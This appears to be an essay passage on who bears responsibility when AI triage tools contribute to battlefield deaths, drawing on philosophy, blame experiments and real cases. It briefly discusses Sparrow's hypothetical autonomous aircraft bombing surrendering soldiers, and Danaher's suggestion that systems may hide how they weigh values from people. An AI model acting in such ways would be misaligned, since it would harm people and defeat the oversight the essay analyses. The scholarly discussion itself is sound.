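A family that cannot sue the army may seek accountability by demanding that someone be punished. New Zealand offers a rough test, because since 1974 a public scheme there has compensated injured people without proof of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue. In the 1980s and 1990s, prosecutors charged a series of doctors with manslaughter, including an anaesthetist who had injected the wrong drug in an emergency. Some observers attributed these prosecutions to the restriction on lawsuits.

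But at that time ordinary negligence was enough for a conviction. In 1997 Parliament required a "major departure" from the expected standard of care, and such prosecutions became much rarer, although the ban on lawsuits remained. The low threshold for guilt therefore seems to have mattered more than the ban.

An American medic is in roughly the position of a New Zealand doctor before 1997. The family cannot sue, and simple negligence is enough for dereliction or negligent homicide. Yet American medics have not faced a run of courts-martial comparable to New Zealand's prosecutions. One likely reason is that commanders and military lawyers, not bereaved families, decide whom to charge, and they may not want to publicise their own unit's failings. The claim that blocked lawsuits lead to more prosecutions of medics is plausible but unproven.

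Blocking lawsuits more clearly limits what people can find out. Hencely's lawyers can demand documents from Fluor. A family using the military claims process has no such right and cannot see the confidential reviews of the patient's care. GAO analysed three years of safety reports from field hospitals and similar settings, but left the results out of its published report because the Pentagon considered them sensitive. A court-martial may be public, but it deals with what the accused did, so the purchase of the tablet may hardly come up.

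A public inquiry can look further back than a court-martial. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave spent almost two years investigating how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had judged the ageing aircraft safe. His 2009 report criticised the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and named individual officers, managers and engineers whose safety work had been poor. He could not punish them, but a court-martial of the crew's colleagues would not have reached them.

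## Does algorithmic triage leave deaths for which nobody is responsible?

Even an inquiry as thorough as Haddon-Cave's might find that nobody was at fault for a soldier's death after algorithmic triage. Armies are used to deaths that are nobody's fault. But some philosophers expect learning machines to produce a more troubling kind of case, which they call a responsibility gap, in which a harm looks like somebody's wrongdoing but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

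### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the old principle that a person is responsible for what he does only if he knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well, because the user can learn from the operating manual what to expect and so has control. If he uses a candle normally and burns his house down, he is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

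Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose later routes. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sensible and correctly written, and that the rover's choice of route depended on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible, because neither the operator nor the programmer had enough control.

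Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers could not control a system built to make its own choices, any more than parents can control their adult children. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but too young to answer for what he does.

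For a triage tool, the argument would run as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if he could foresee it and could control whether it happened.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning system will output.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm that its outputs cause.

Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for each killing in war, partly because the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He concludes that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons. His conclusion is hard to apply to triage, where refusing to use a machine can also lead to deaths.

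### Why the argument is weaker for a tool that only advises

The argument's weak point is its premise that nobody has foresight or control. The rover went into the hole because of a route it had selected itself, but a tablet's ranking affects a casualty only when a medic acts on it. Although the medic cannot control the ranking, he can normally decide whether to follow it.

People can also foresee more than the premise implies. A developer can know that his software will misjudge some soldiers with hidden bleeding, and can estimate roughly how many from tests, even if he cannot know that it will misjudge a particular soldier. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote about lifts. He writes that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

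People can be responsible for a decision without being able to guarantee its result. We hold surgeons responsible for choosing to operate even when the odds are terrible. Similarly, if an officer who relies on the US Army's haemorrhage app knows that about one in 14 casualties with a low reading may still be bleeding after a bad explosion, he knows enough to be responsible for how his medics use the app.

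Matthias's argument is stronger for systems that keep learning after delivery, because the software has changed since it was tested. But an army can avoid this problem by freezing the software between updates and testing each new version.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, object more broadly that doctors' decisions can be judged even though doctors are routinely uncertain about what is causing a patient's symptoms or whether a drug will work. If a cancer fails to respond to treatment and the patient dies, the question is whether the treatment was justified given what the doctor knew. The same applies to relying on an AI. If the AI fails in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, there may be no wrongdoing, just as when a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug.

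Sparrow also wrote the paper on killer robots, but the two papers are compatible. The aircraft in the killer robots paper had something like goals of its own. Sparrow and Hatherley think a responsibility gap would arise only if a machine had at least a semblance of agency, and they saw none in the medical AI that existed or was in prospect when they wrote.

The comparison with drugs is good, but it depends on somebody having measured the risks, as they have for lithium. If nobody has measured how often a tablet computer misses internal bleeding, the people who issued it have probably failed in their duty.

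### Choosing to use a risky tool

A person controlled the decision to issue the tablet, even if nobody controlled the ranking. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for long-range artillery. An officer who opens fire knows that shells sometimes miss, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the comparison does not hold for a weapon that chooses its own targets. But artillery is a fairly good comparison for a triage tablet, which is an instrument with an error rate and does not treat or abandon anyone.

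But being responsible for taking a risk is different from deserving blame for it. Suppose a tool saves ten soldiers for every two who die because of its errors, and no better tool exists. The officer who issued it should be able to explain those two deaths to the families, but they would have no good reason to blame him. Simpson draws this distinction for military AI in general in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, arguing that when such a system kills the wrong people, some person or institution is always responsible, but possibly nobody is blameworthy.

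This works only if there is a way to tell whether a risk was reasonable. In earlier work, Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed that the tolerated failure rate should be as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to begging the question, because people disagree about what reasonable care for AI would be. Their criticism is fair for those who build and buy triage tools, but it is less of a problem for medics, because examining a casualty who looks unwell was part of reasonable care long before algorithmic triage.

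Responsibility also depends on who chose to use the software. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) treats AI as a supporting tool and holds the individual doctor responsible for using it safely in diagnosis, as with other medical devices. That is reasonable for a consultant who can decline to use the software, but less so for an enlisted medic, who may have no say in what his army gives him.

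### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Perhaps several people together have enough control, even if no single person does. According to *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), the American Medical Association has proposed sharing responsibility among developers, the hospital that uses the AI, and the clinician. Sparrow and Hatherley divide it similarly. The designer is responsible for how the system performs, the institution and the physician usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output. In an army, the corresponding parties would be the company that developed the system, the command and the medic.

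This division is sensible if each of them controls his own part. There may still be nobody to blame for a particular death, because all three may have done their jobs properly.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous military robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A general could accept it for a triage tool. If the tool failed, he would have to explain the failure, apologise and perhaps resign. Knowing this, he might read the test results more carefully before he agreed.

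His signature would not make him guilty, however. A criminal court must find that the defendant was himself at fault, and volunteering to take responsibility does not put him at fault. It would also be unfair to blame him for a death that he had done everything reasonable to prevent. The proposal is valuable because it ensures that someone will answer the family's questions, but it does not make him a wrongdoer if he did nothing wrong.

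### The medic who can neither check nor refuse

Those who argue that a responsibility gap exists can reasonably reply that the human who supposedly controls the outcome may have hardly more control than the rover's operator on Earth.

Matthias described this problem in 2004. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He points out that if an expert were available to confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, nobody would need the program. Similarly, an army gives an enlisted medic a triage tablet partly because no trauma surgeon is present.

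Simpson gives a more extreme example, in which a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while a sailor holds down a button to authorise the firing. She is formally in control, since the gun stops if she lets go. But she has no time to judge any target, and letting go could be disastrous. Simpson doubts that she is responsible for the gun's mistakes. He adds that it would be exploitative for a military to put her in that position so that it could blame her instead of itself.

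A medic whose tablet ranks a man with hidden bleeding sixth may examine him and find nothing wrong, because there is nothing to see or feel. If the medic also has an absolute order to follow the ranking, he lacks both the knowledge and the alternatives that responsibility requires under Matthias's conditions. His army's documents may still describe the final decision as his, but he is responsible in name only.

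*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, explains that designers who restrict what an overseer can do may improve safety, but may also undermine the genuine responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. An army that forbids overrides because medics often override badly would face this dilemma.

Most medics will have partial control over triage decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that a system can change what a person notices and how confident he feels, even when he keeps the formal right to decide. Festor's and Choudhury's experiments had very different results, which suggests that how much this matters depends on the task. An army therefore has to test whether its medics catch the tool's errors, and can't simply declare that they are in charge.

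The medic's control may also shrink over time. Lee and colleagues expect future triage drones to be more autonomous than the British ATRACT drone, and possibly fully autonomous. They warn of "automation creep", in which the system gradually displaces human judgement. If a medic approves hundreds of rankings and almost all are right, his approval may become a formality even though nobody decided that it should.

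This is a strong argument against blaming the medic, but it does not show that nobody is responsible. Someone wrote the absolute order, and someone decided to send medics out with a tool the medics could not check. Those people had time and alternatives. Simpson reaches a similar conclusion and thinks responsibility will move from commanders to the institutions that authorise and regulate military AI.

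He then goes too far, at least for triage. In his view, a doctor or commander who has made sure that a proven system suits the situation has little left to do but accept its advice, and deserves neither blame nor praise for the result. But a medic often has evidence that the system lacks, such as a patient in front of him who is turning grey and talking nonsense. As long as the medic can check the ranking against what he sees and is free to act on what he finds, he still has some responsibility.

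### Telling a gap from other cases without a culprit

Several kinds of death can leave a family with nobody to blame, and only one of them is a responsibility gap.

| Kind of case | Did anyone do wrong? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident without fault | No, and a human who made the same decision on the same information would not have done wrong either | No sensor or medic could have detected the bleeding |
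| Many small faults | Yes, several people did, each of them slightly | The developer tested too little, and the instructor rushed the course |
| Fault that nobody can prove | Yes, but the evidence is missing | The tablet's log is lost, or nobody can show that the delay killed him |
| Responsibility gap | No, although a human who made the same decision on the same information would have done wrong | The tool had clear warning signs and ranked him low, and everyone had good reason to trust it |

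Sparrow's aircraft belongs in the last row, since a pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal. Sparrow accepts that war also produces accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

To see how a gap could arise in triage, suppose the tablet recorded the soldier's pulse rising and his blood pressure falling for 20 minutes. Any competent medic who saw those figures would have moved him up the list. The software left him sixth because of a flaw that thorough testing had not revealed, and the screen showed only his place in the ranking. The medic had checked him a minute after the explosion, found nothing wrong, and was then busy with other casualties. A human who left him sixth despite those figures would have been careless, but in this case perhaps nobody was.

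Such cases are probably rare, because there is often someone to criticise. In this example, the designers could have displayed the pulse and blood pressure next to the ranking. If they had no good reason to leave them out, the death was partly their fault.

Cases with many small faults are likely to be more common. Imagine 1,000 casualties with hidden bleeding. A carefully tested tool ranks 100 of them too low, and a carelessly tested one ranks 150 too low. Well-trained medics catch 60% of these errors, and poorly trained medics catch 40%. If the tool's developer and the medics' instructor are both careful, the medics miss 40 errors. If either one alone is careless, they miss 60. If both are careless, they miss 90.

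Together, the two failings add 50 uncaught errors, although each alone would have added only 20. The other ten happen only because both people were careless, so neither can blame them entirely on the other. There is plenty of fault, but it is difficult to punish because it is spread across both people.

If someone was at fault for a death but nobody can prove it, the problem is a lack of evidence, and better logs, autopsies and flight records would help. They could not close a true responsibility gap, because complete records would only confirm that nobody did wrong.

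Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate over responsibility gaps partly repeats an older one about what role feelings such as resentment should play in our ideas of responsibility. A widow may naturally feel that someone must be to blame for her husband's death. Her resentment is a good reason to investigate, but it is not evidence that the investigation will find a culprit.

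### Responsibility beyond blame

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is only one of four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken:

- Culpability means deserving blame for wrongdoing, on the basis of intention, knowledge or control.
- Moral accountability is a person's duty to explain his reasons and actions to others.
- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public forum, which can question and judge them.
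- Active responsibility looks ahead. It is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals.

They also point out that a responsibility gap can arise without machine learning, since large bureaucracies could make it hard to find anyone culpable long before AI existed.

Triage tools seem more likely to damage moral accountability than culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient because she does not know how the software reached it. Similarly, a medic who behaved properly might be unable to explain to a dead man's brother why the man was sixth in line for treatment, beyond saying that a tablet ranked him sixth.

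*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes a clinical system that records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option, so that reviewers can go through a missed diagnosis step by step. A similar record from the tablet would at least let the medic tell the brother which readings it had and what probability it gave to internal bleeding.

AI can weaken public accountability by moving decisions to people whom the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how computer systems in government have shifted discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, some of whom work for private companies. A software team building a triage tool may decide how much a weak pulse should count compared with a visible wound. That choice is partly medical policy, and a parliament or military inquiry should be able to ask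 who made it and why.

Active responsibility can fail in two ways. People may not realise they have a duty, like a manager who thinks preventing harm from his product is somebody else's job. Or they may know their duty but be unable to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a soldier who knows the law but uses an AI weapon illegally because he lacks training or cannot resist pressure from his superiors. Similarly, a medic may know he should check his patients but have never practised rejecting a tablet's recommendation. Unlike the other failures, this one can be corrected before anyone dies.

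### Should a machine make the tragic choices?

Most of these writers assume that a responsibility gap is bad. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome one, and calls medical triage perhaps the clearest example of the tragic choices he has in mind.

A tragic choice, in Danaher's sense, is one in which two moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy both. A doctor who can save only one of two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail somebody she had a duty to help, whichever she chooses. Danaher borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief, because the obligation we did not meet stays with us. If I think I married on a Friday and then learn that the date fell on a Saturday, my old belief disappears. But if I want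 to go to both Aruba and New York this summer and choose Aruba, I may go on wishing I had seen New York.

Danaher describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. We can tell ourselves that it was not really tragic, which is comforting but false. We can take responsibility for it, which is honest, though it can lead to guilt and unfair blame. Or we can hand the choice to someone else, who then bears the burden, as Facebook's content moderators do when they view traumatic material so that others don't have to.

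A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, but Danaher thinks people benefit from this only if they accept that nobody is responsible for how the machine resolves the conflict. A doctor who is still expected to answer for the outcome has not been relieved of much.

He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to think reliable. He also accepts that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. He then answers four objections.

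One objection to using AI to relieve people of a terrible choice is that a lottery would do so just as well and is cheaper. Danaher agrees that lots are sometimes appropriate, but he thinks machines are more useful when there are many unevenly balanced considerations to weigh.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine allocate hospital resources are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated the resources themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself is tragic. He compares it to arbitration, where the people who bring a dispute do not make the arbitrator's decision. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for a tragic choice.

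Delegating decisions to a machine gives dishonest people an excuse, because a company or an army could hide its own decisions behind a complicated system. Danaher acknowledges this danger. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests that insurance funds could compensate anyone harmed.

**Programming the machine makes the choice more explicit.** The burden of choosing returns, because someone has to tell the software how to trade one value against another. Danaher admits that this can happen, but argues that designers can build systems that do not reveal how they balance competing values, and that hiding this may sometimes be better than transparency.

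Danaher is right that choosing is a real burden. A medic with one bag of blood and two friends with the same wound will probably think about his choice for the rest of his life, and it would be cruel to accuse him as well.

But Williams's argument does not cover the soldier in the worked case, who was ranked sixth because the tool misjudged how badly he was hurt. In Williams's terms, this is closer to a mistaken belief, such as having the wrong date for a wedding, than to a conflict between desires, such as wanting two different holidays. An accurate tool would have ranked the soldier correctly, leaving no conflict between equal claims. Calling every triage decision tragic would excuse errors like this one along with impossible choices.

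Today's tools do not offer the relief that Danaher wants either, because they leave the final decision to the medic. If he overrides the tool, he may also have to live with knowing that he went against its recommendation. To relieve him, an army would have to tell medics to follow the tool when two casualties have equal claims, and tell families about this instruction.

The weakest part of the argument, at least for war, is its defence of opaque machines. If nobody can see how a tool weighs different factors, nobody can easily tell whether it is unlawfully considering which side a patient is on. When two casualties' medical needs really are equal, drawing lots would also spare the medic the choice, and everyone could see how it was made.

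A review in Jotwell notes that Danaher deals more with moral responsibility than with legal liability. An army that accepted his argument would still have to write it into its orders and regulations before a medic could rely on it at a court-martial.

### Sorting the five versions

| Version | Most likely kind of case | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing visible contradicted the ranking | Accident without fault | Careless testing, or warning signs that the tool recorded but did not show |
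| 2. The soldier was pale and confused, with a rising pulse | Ordinary fault, if the medic had time to check him | Having no time, which shifts attention to training and staffing |
| 3. A standing order told medics to follow the ranking | The commander's responsibility, with or without blame | Freedom to depart from the ranking, which gives the medic a share |
| 4. The medic overrode a correct ranking | An honest mistake or ordinary fault, depending on his reasons | An order or a design that misled him |
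| 5. Someone had set the tool to favour the medic's own unit | Deliberate wrongdoing by whoever chose the setting | A bias that the tool learned without anyone choosing it |

In Version 1, nobody is to blame, but the army still has responsibilities. It should explain to the family why the soldier waited and find out whether the tool will make the same mistake again.

Version 2 may end without a conviction because it is so hard to prove that earlier treatment would have saved the man. That failure of proof would not be a responsibility gap. If the medic had a free minute and ignored the man when he was plainly deteriorating, the medic did wrong whether or not the delay caused the death.

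In Version 3, a medic who had no way to check the ranking and no permission to depart from it was responsible in name only. The commander is responsible for removing the medic's discretion, but does not necessarily deserve blame for it.

Version 4 leaves no responsibility gap, even though a learning system was present throughout, because the system gave the right advice and a human knowingly made the decision.

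In Version 5, the army may be unable to find out who chose the setting. Someone is still at fault, even if nobody can prove who. If the army kept no record of who could change the setting, that is also a failure of public accountability.

The case that comes closest to a true responsibility gap is a tool that learned from old treatment records to rank prisoners lower. A medic who put a dying man last because he was a prisoner would plainly be doing wrong. The tool has the same effect on the prisoner, but perhaps nobody intended it, and reasonable tests might have missed it. Any gap would begin to close once someone with the power to correct the tool noticed the pattern.

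## Does blame fall on the person nearest the patient?

After a death, people may blame the medic even if several others were at fault, or nobody was. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that this is a recurring risk when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

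Elish argues that blame was misplaced. She accepts that the operators in her main cases made serious mistakes, but she objects that the public looked no further than those mistakes.

### Elish's cases

In March 1979 a relief valve jammed open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

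Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft hit the water within four and a half minutes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. This aircraft still had the old ones.

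The pilots died in the crash and could not be tried, but French courts tried Airbus and Air France. A court acquitted both in 2023 because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, and both said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). Elish was right about the early coverage, but 17 years after the crash a court blamed the companies.

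Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while the technician's screen indicated that no dose had been delivered. Injured patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points to two differences from her other cases. The overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, by which time inquiries had traced the fault, and the technicians could detect the fault only through patients' complaints of pain.

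This suggests that Version 1 of the worked case should resemble the Therac-25 case, because nothing the combat medic could see contradicted the ranking. Version 2 is more dangerous for him because the soldier was pale and confused. People can say the medic should have noticed, just as they can say the Air France pilots should have recognised a stall. They may not ask how many other wounds he was treating or who had taught him to trust the tablet.

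### The easiest person to sue

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a related claim about hospitals. A heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. A liability sink is a clinician who absorbs legal liability for advice from software that he cannot fully understand or control. (Lawton, who runs clinical AI at an English hospital trust, declares among his competing interests that he is a potential liability sink himself.)

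*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that in England a patient can prove a claim against the doctor more easily than one against the software company. To sue the company, the patient must find and prove a defect in an opaque product, which requires expensive experts. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital pays if it succeeds. But a court must first find the doctor at fault, and the paper points out that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even when the employer pays.

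The theory predicts that a combat medic will face the claim because the case against him is the simplest. This matters little for lawsuits, since families can seldom sue over care in battle, but military prosecutors face a similar choice of whom to charge. They can prove a case against the medic with his training record and two witnesses from his platoon, while a case against the supplier may depend on test files that belong to a company outside military jurisdiction.

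### Is it safer to follow the tool or override it?

Neither theory settles which choice attracts more blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults in March 2020 to judge a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

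Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. A higher score in the table means participants found the decision more reasonable.

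| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, later study | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated overriding standard advice lowest. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor followed or overrode it mattered much less. Americans in 2020 still slightly preferred the doctor who followed it, but in the later study all three groups judged following and overriding it about equally reasonable.

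A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual dose, so people may be judging him for the dose as well as for disobeying the AI. It is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 with the AI's support and 4.55 against its advice, a difference of 1.22. The difference was also 1.22 for the unusual dose. In the later American sample, it was 0.42 for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the earlier pattern held up, but the AI's support raised scores by only about a third as much.

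Radiology is closer to triage, because the doctor's mistake is to miss something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a bleed in the brain, just over 56% sided with the patient if the case did not mention AI, 50% if the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

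Knowing the AI's error rate affected participants' judgments. Among those told how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal, only a third sided with the patient if both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. A medic's lawyer should therefore want the tool's test results in evidence, although they may embarrass the army that bought it.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up study in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had wrongly rejected an AI's correct warning. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 when he had also read it beforehand without the AI. A medic who examines the casualties before looking at the tablet may therefore be less likely to be blamed if he later overrides it. But the radiologist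 who read the scan beforehand also read it twice, so the study cannot show whether looking first or the extra effort made the difference.

### What this does to a medic's choices

The radiology figures can show how blame might distort triage. Suppose that a medic who follows a wrong ranking has a 50% chance of being blamed, and one who overrides a correct ranking has a 75% chance. Let p be the probability that the ranking is wrong. A medic who cares only about avoiding blame will override it when

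p × 50% > (1 − p) × 75%

which means when p is above 60%. If either mistake would do equal harm, the casualties do best when he overrides at anything above 50%. Between 50% and 60%, he protects himself by following a ranking that he believes is probably wrong. The exact figures come from laypeople judging a hospital radiologist and will not hold in a war, but any similar imbalance would push medics the same way.

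Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, sees the same incentive in hospitals. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes him as saying that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". He thinks this leads to unnecessary tests for patients. In the field, it might give a helicopter seat to someone who did not need it.

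In Version 4, the medic overrode a correct ranking, so these studies suggest that he would attract more blame than the medic in Version 1. But the tool put a man with no visible wound ahead of others who were bleeding. If that advice looked unusual, the difference in blame should shrink. Version 2 is harder to predict, because in the cancer study nothing about the patient visibly contradicted the AI.

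No published experiment seems to have asked soldiers or military judges about a death after algorithmic triage. The German doctors, who were more lenient than either group from the general public, may judge much as clinical peer reviewers would. Members of a court-martial would know more than most jurors about working under fire, but they might also take disobedience more seriously.

The cancer experiments also asked only about the doctor, so they cannot show whether blame moves to him from the hospital or the software company. Other research gives Elish some support. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants put more blame on whichever agent, human or AI, chose and carried out the harmful act. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), surveys show that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted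 care, while physicians more often name developers and institutions. The same paper also cites evidence that institutions receive more blame after AI-related harm, so not all of the blame falls on the doctor.

Findings conflict on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study of shared driving in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

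### The Uber driver, the nurse and the gunship

Real cases show who was held responsible. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. A year earlier Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

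In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and received three years' supervised probation. Federal investigators had named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised drivers. Prosecutors therefore charged only one of the parties that the investigators had faulted.

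I would not call Vasquez blameless, and the comparison with a medic is imperfect.

Her only task was to watch the road, but a medic who is not looking at the sixth casualty is usually treating another one. Her case is a better guide to judging a medic who spends a quiet minute looking at a screen.

A hospital case from Tennessee is closer to triage. In December 2017 the nurse RaDonda Vaught used the override function of an automated drug cabinet to fetch a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She took out a paralysing drug by mistake, and Murphey died. Vaught had missed several warnings, but nurses there often used the override because of technical problems. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and she received three years' probation. Nobody prosecuted the hospital. A prosecutor could similarly describe a medic's override of a triage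 algorithm as a choice to bypass a safeguard, although Vaught's override unlocked a drug rather than rejecting a recommendation.

The American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 fits Elish's theory less well. The gunship's communications had partly failed, and its targeting system pointed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a description. Shortly before they fired, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had a list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general as well as the aircrew and the Special Forces team on the ground.

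Blame therefore went some way up the chain of command, but it did not visibly reach anyone who had supplied or maintained the faulty equipment. Médecins Sans Frontières never learned who was ultimately responsible. After a triage death, military discipline could likewise reach the colonel who issued the tablet more easily than the engineer who designed it.

### Devitt's "cooked apples"

Armies often blame harm to civilians on a few bad apples. The philosopher Kate Devitt adds the term "cooked apples" for decent soldiers whom an army puts in situations where they cannot properly exercise their own judgement. She writes about software for choosing targets, but much of her argument applies to triage.

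Software can press a soldier into compliance by combining more data than he could examine and presenting its conclusion fluently and confidently. If he disagrees, he must either go along without knowing why or reject the advice and risk a worse result. Devitt thinks society will then punish him when something goes wrong, while the people who built and fielded the system answer for little. She cites the Uber case and writes that a judge found the driver solely liable. However, no criminal court ever divided the blame between the driver and the company.

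The other danger is that the soldier feels too responsible. Devitt connects this with moral injury, the lasting distress of taking part in something that violates one's values. The medic in Version 1 might blame himself for years, even if every inquiry clears him. Lawton and colleagues warn of a similar effect in hospitals, where clinicians involved in a patient's death can develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake often helps them recover, but that is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made it.

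An experiment with 274 people suggests that operators do not readily pass responsibility to the designers. In *Don't blame me*, participants supervised a simulated drone through ten emergencies, while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. They held the AI and its developer no more responsible when it left them one option than when it left them all six.

Devitt proposes measuring these problems before a system reaches the field. She would take an existing interview method, in which people go back through a decision step by step, and add questions about when they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement, and able to act. She also recommends a workplace safety scorecard from New South Wales, which covers risks such as staff dropping their precautions after six months without an incident, or managers using a tool for something outside its purpose.

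The interviews would be useful, but only for learning how much control medics feel they have. A medic may feel free to override the tablet because the manual says he can, but never do it. An army should therefore compare his answers with his behaviour in exercises where instructors have planted wrong rankings. If he felt in control but caught none of them, he has less control than he thinks.

### The case for keeping the medic responsible

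Elish's theory can make operators sound more helpless than they are. A medic usually has real discretion, and if he had time to help a man who was plainly dying and did not, he deserves blame, even if the company and the commander do too.

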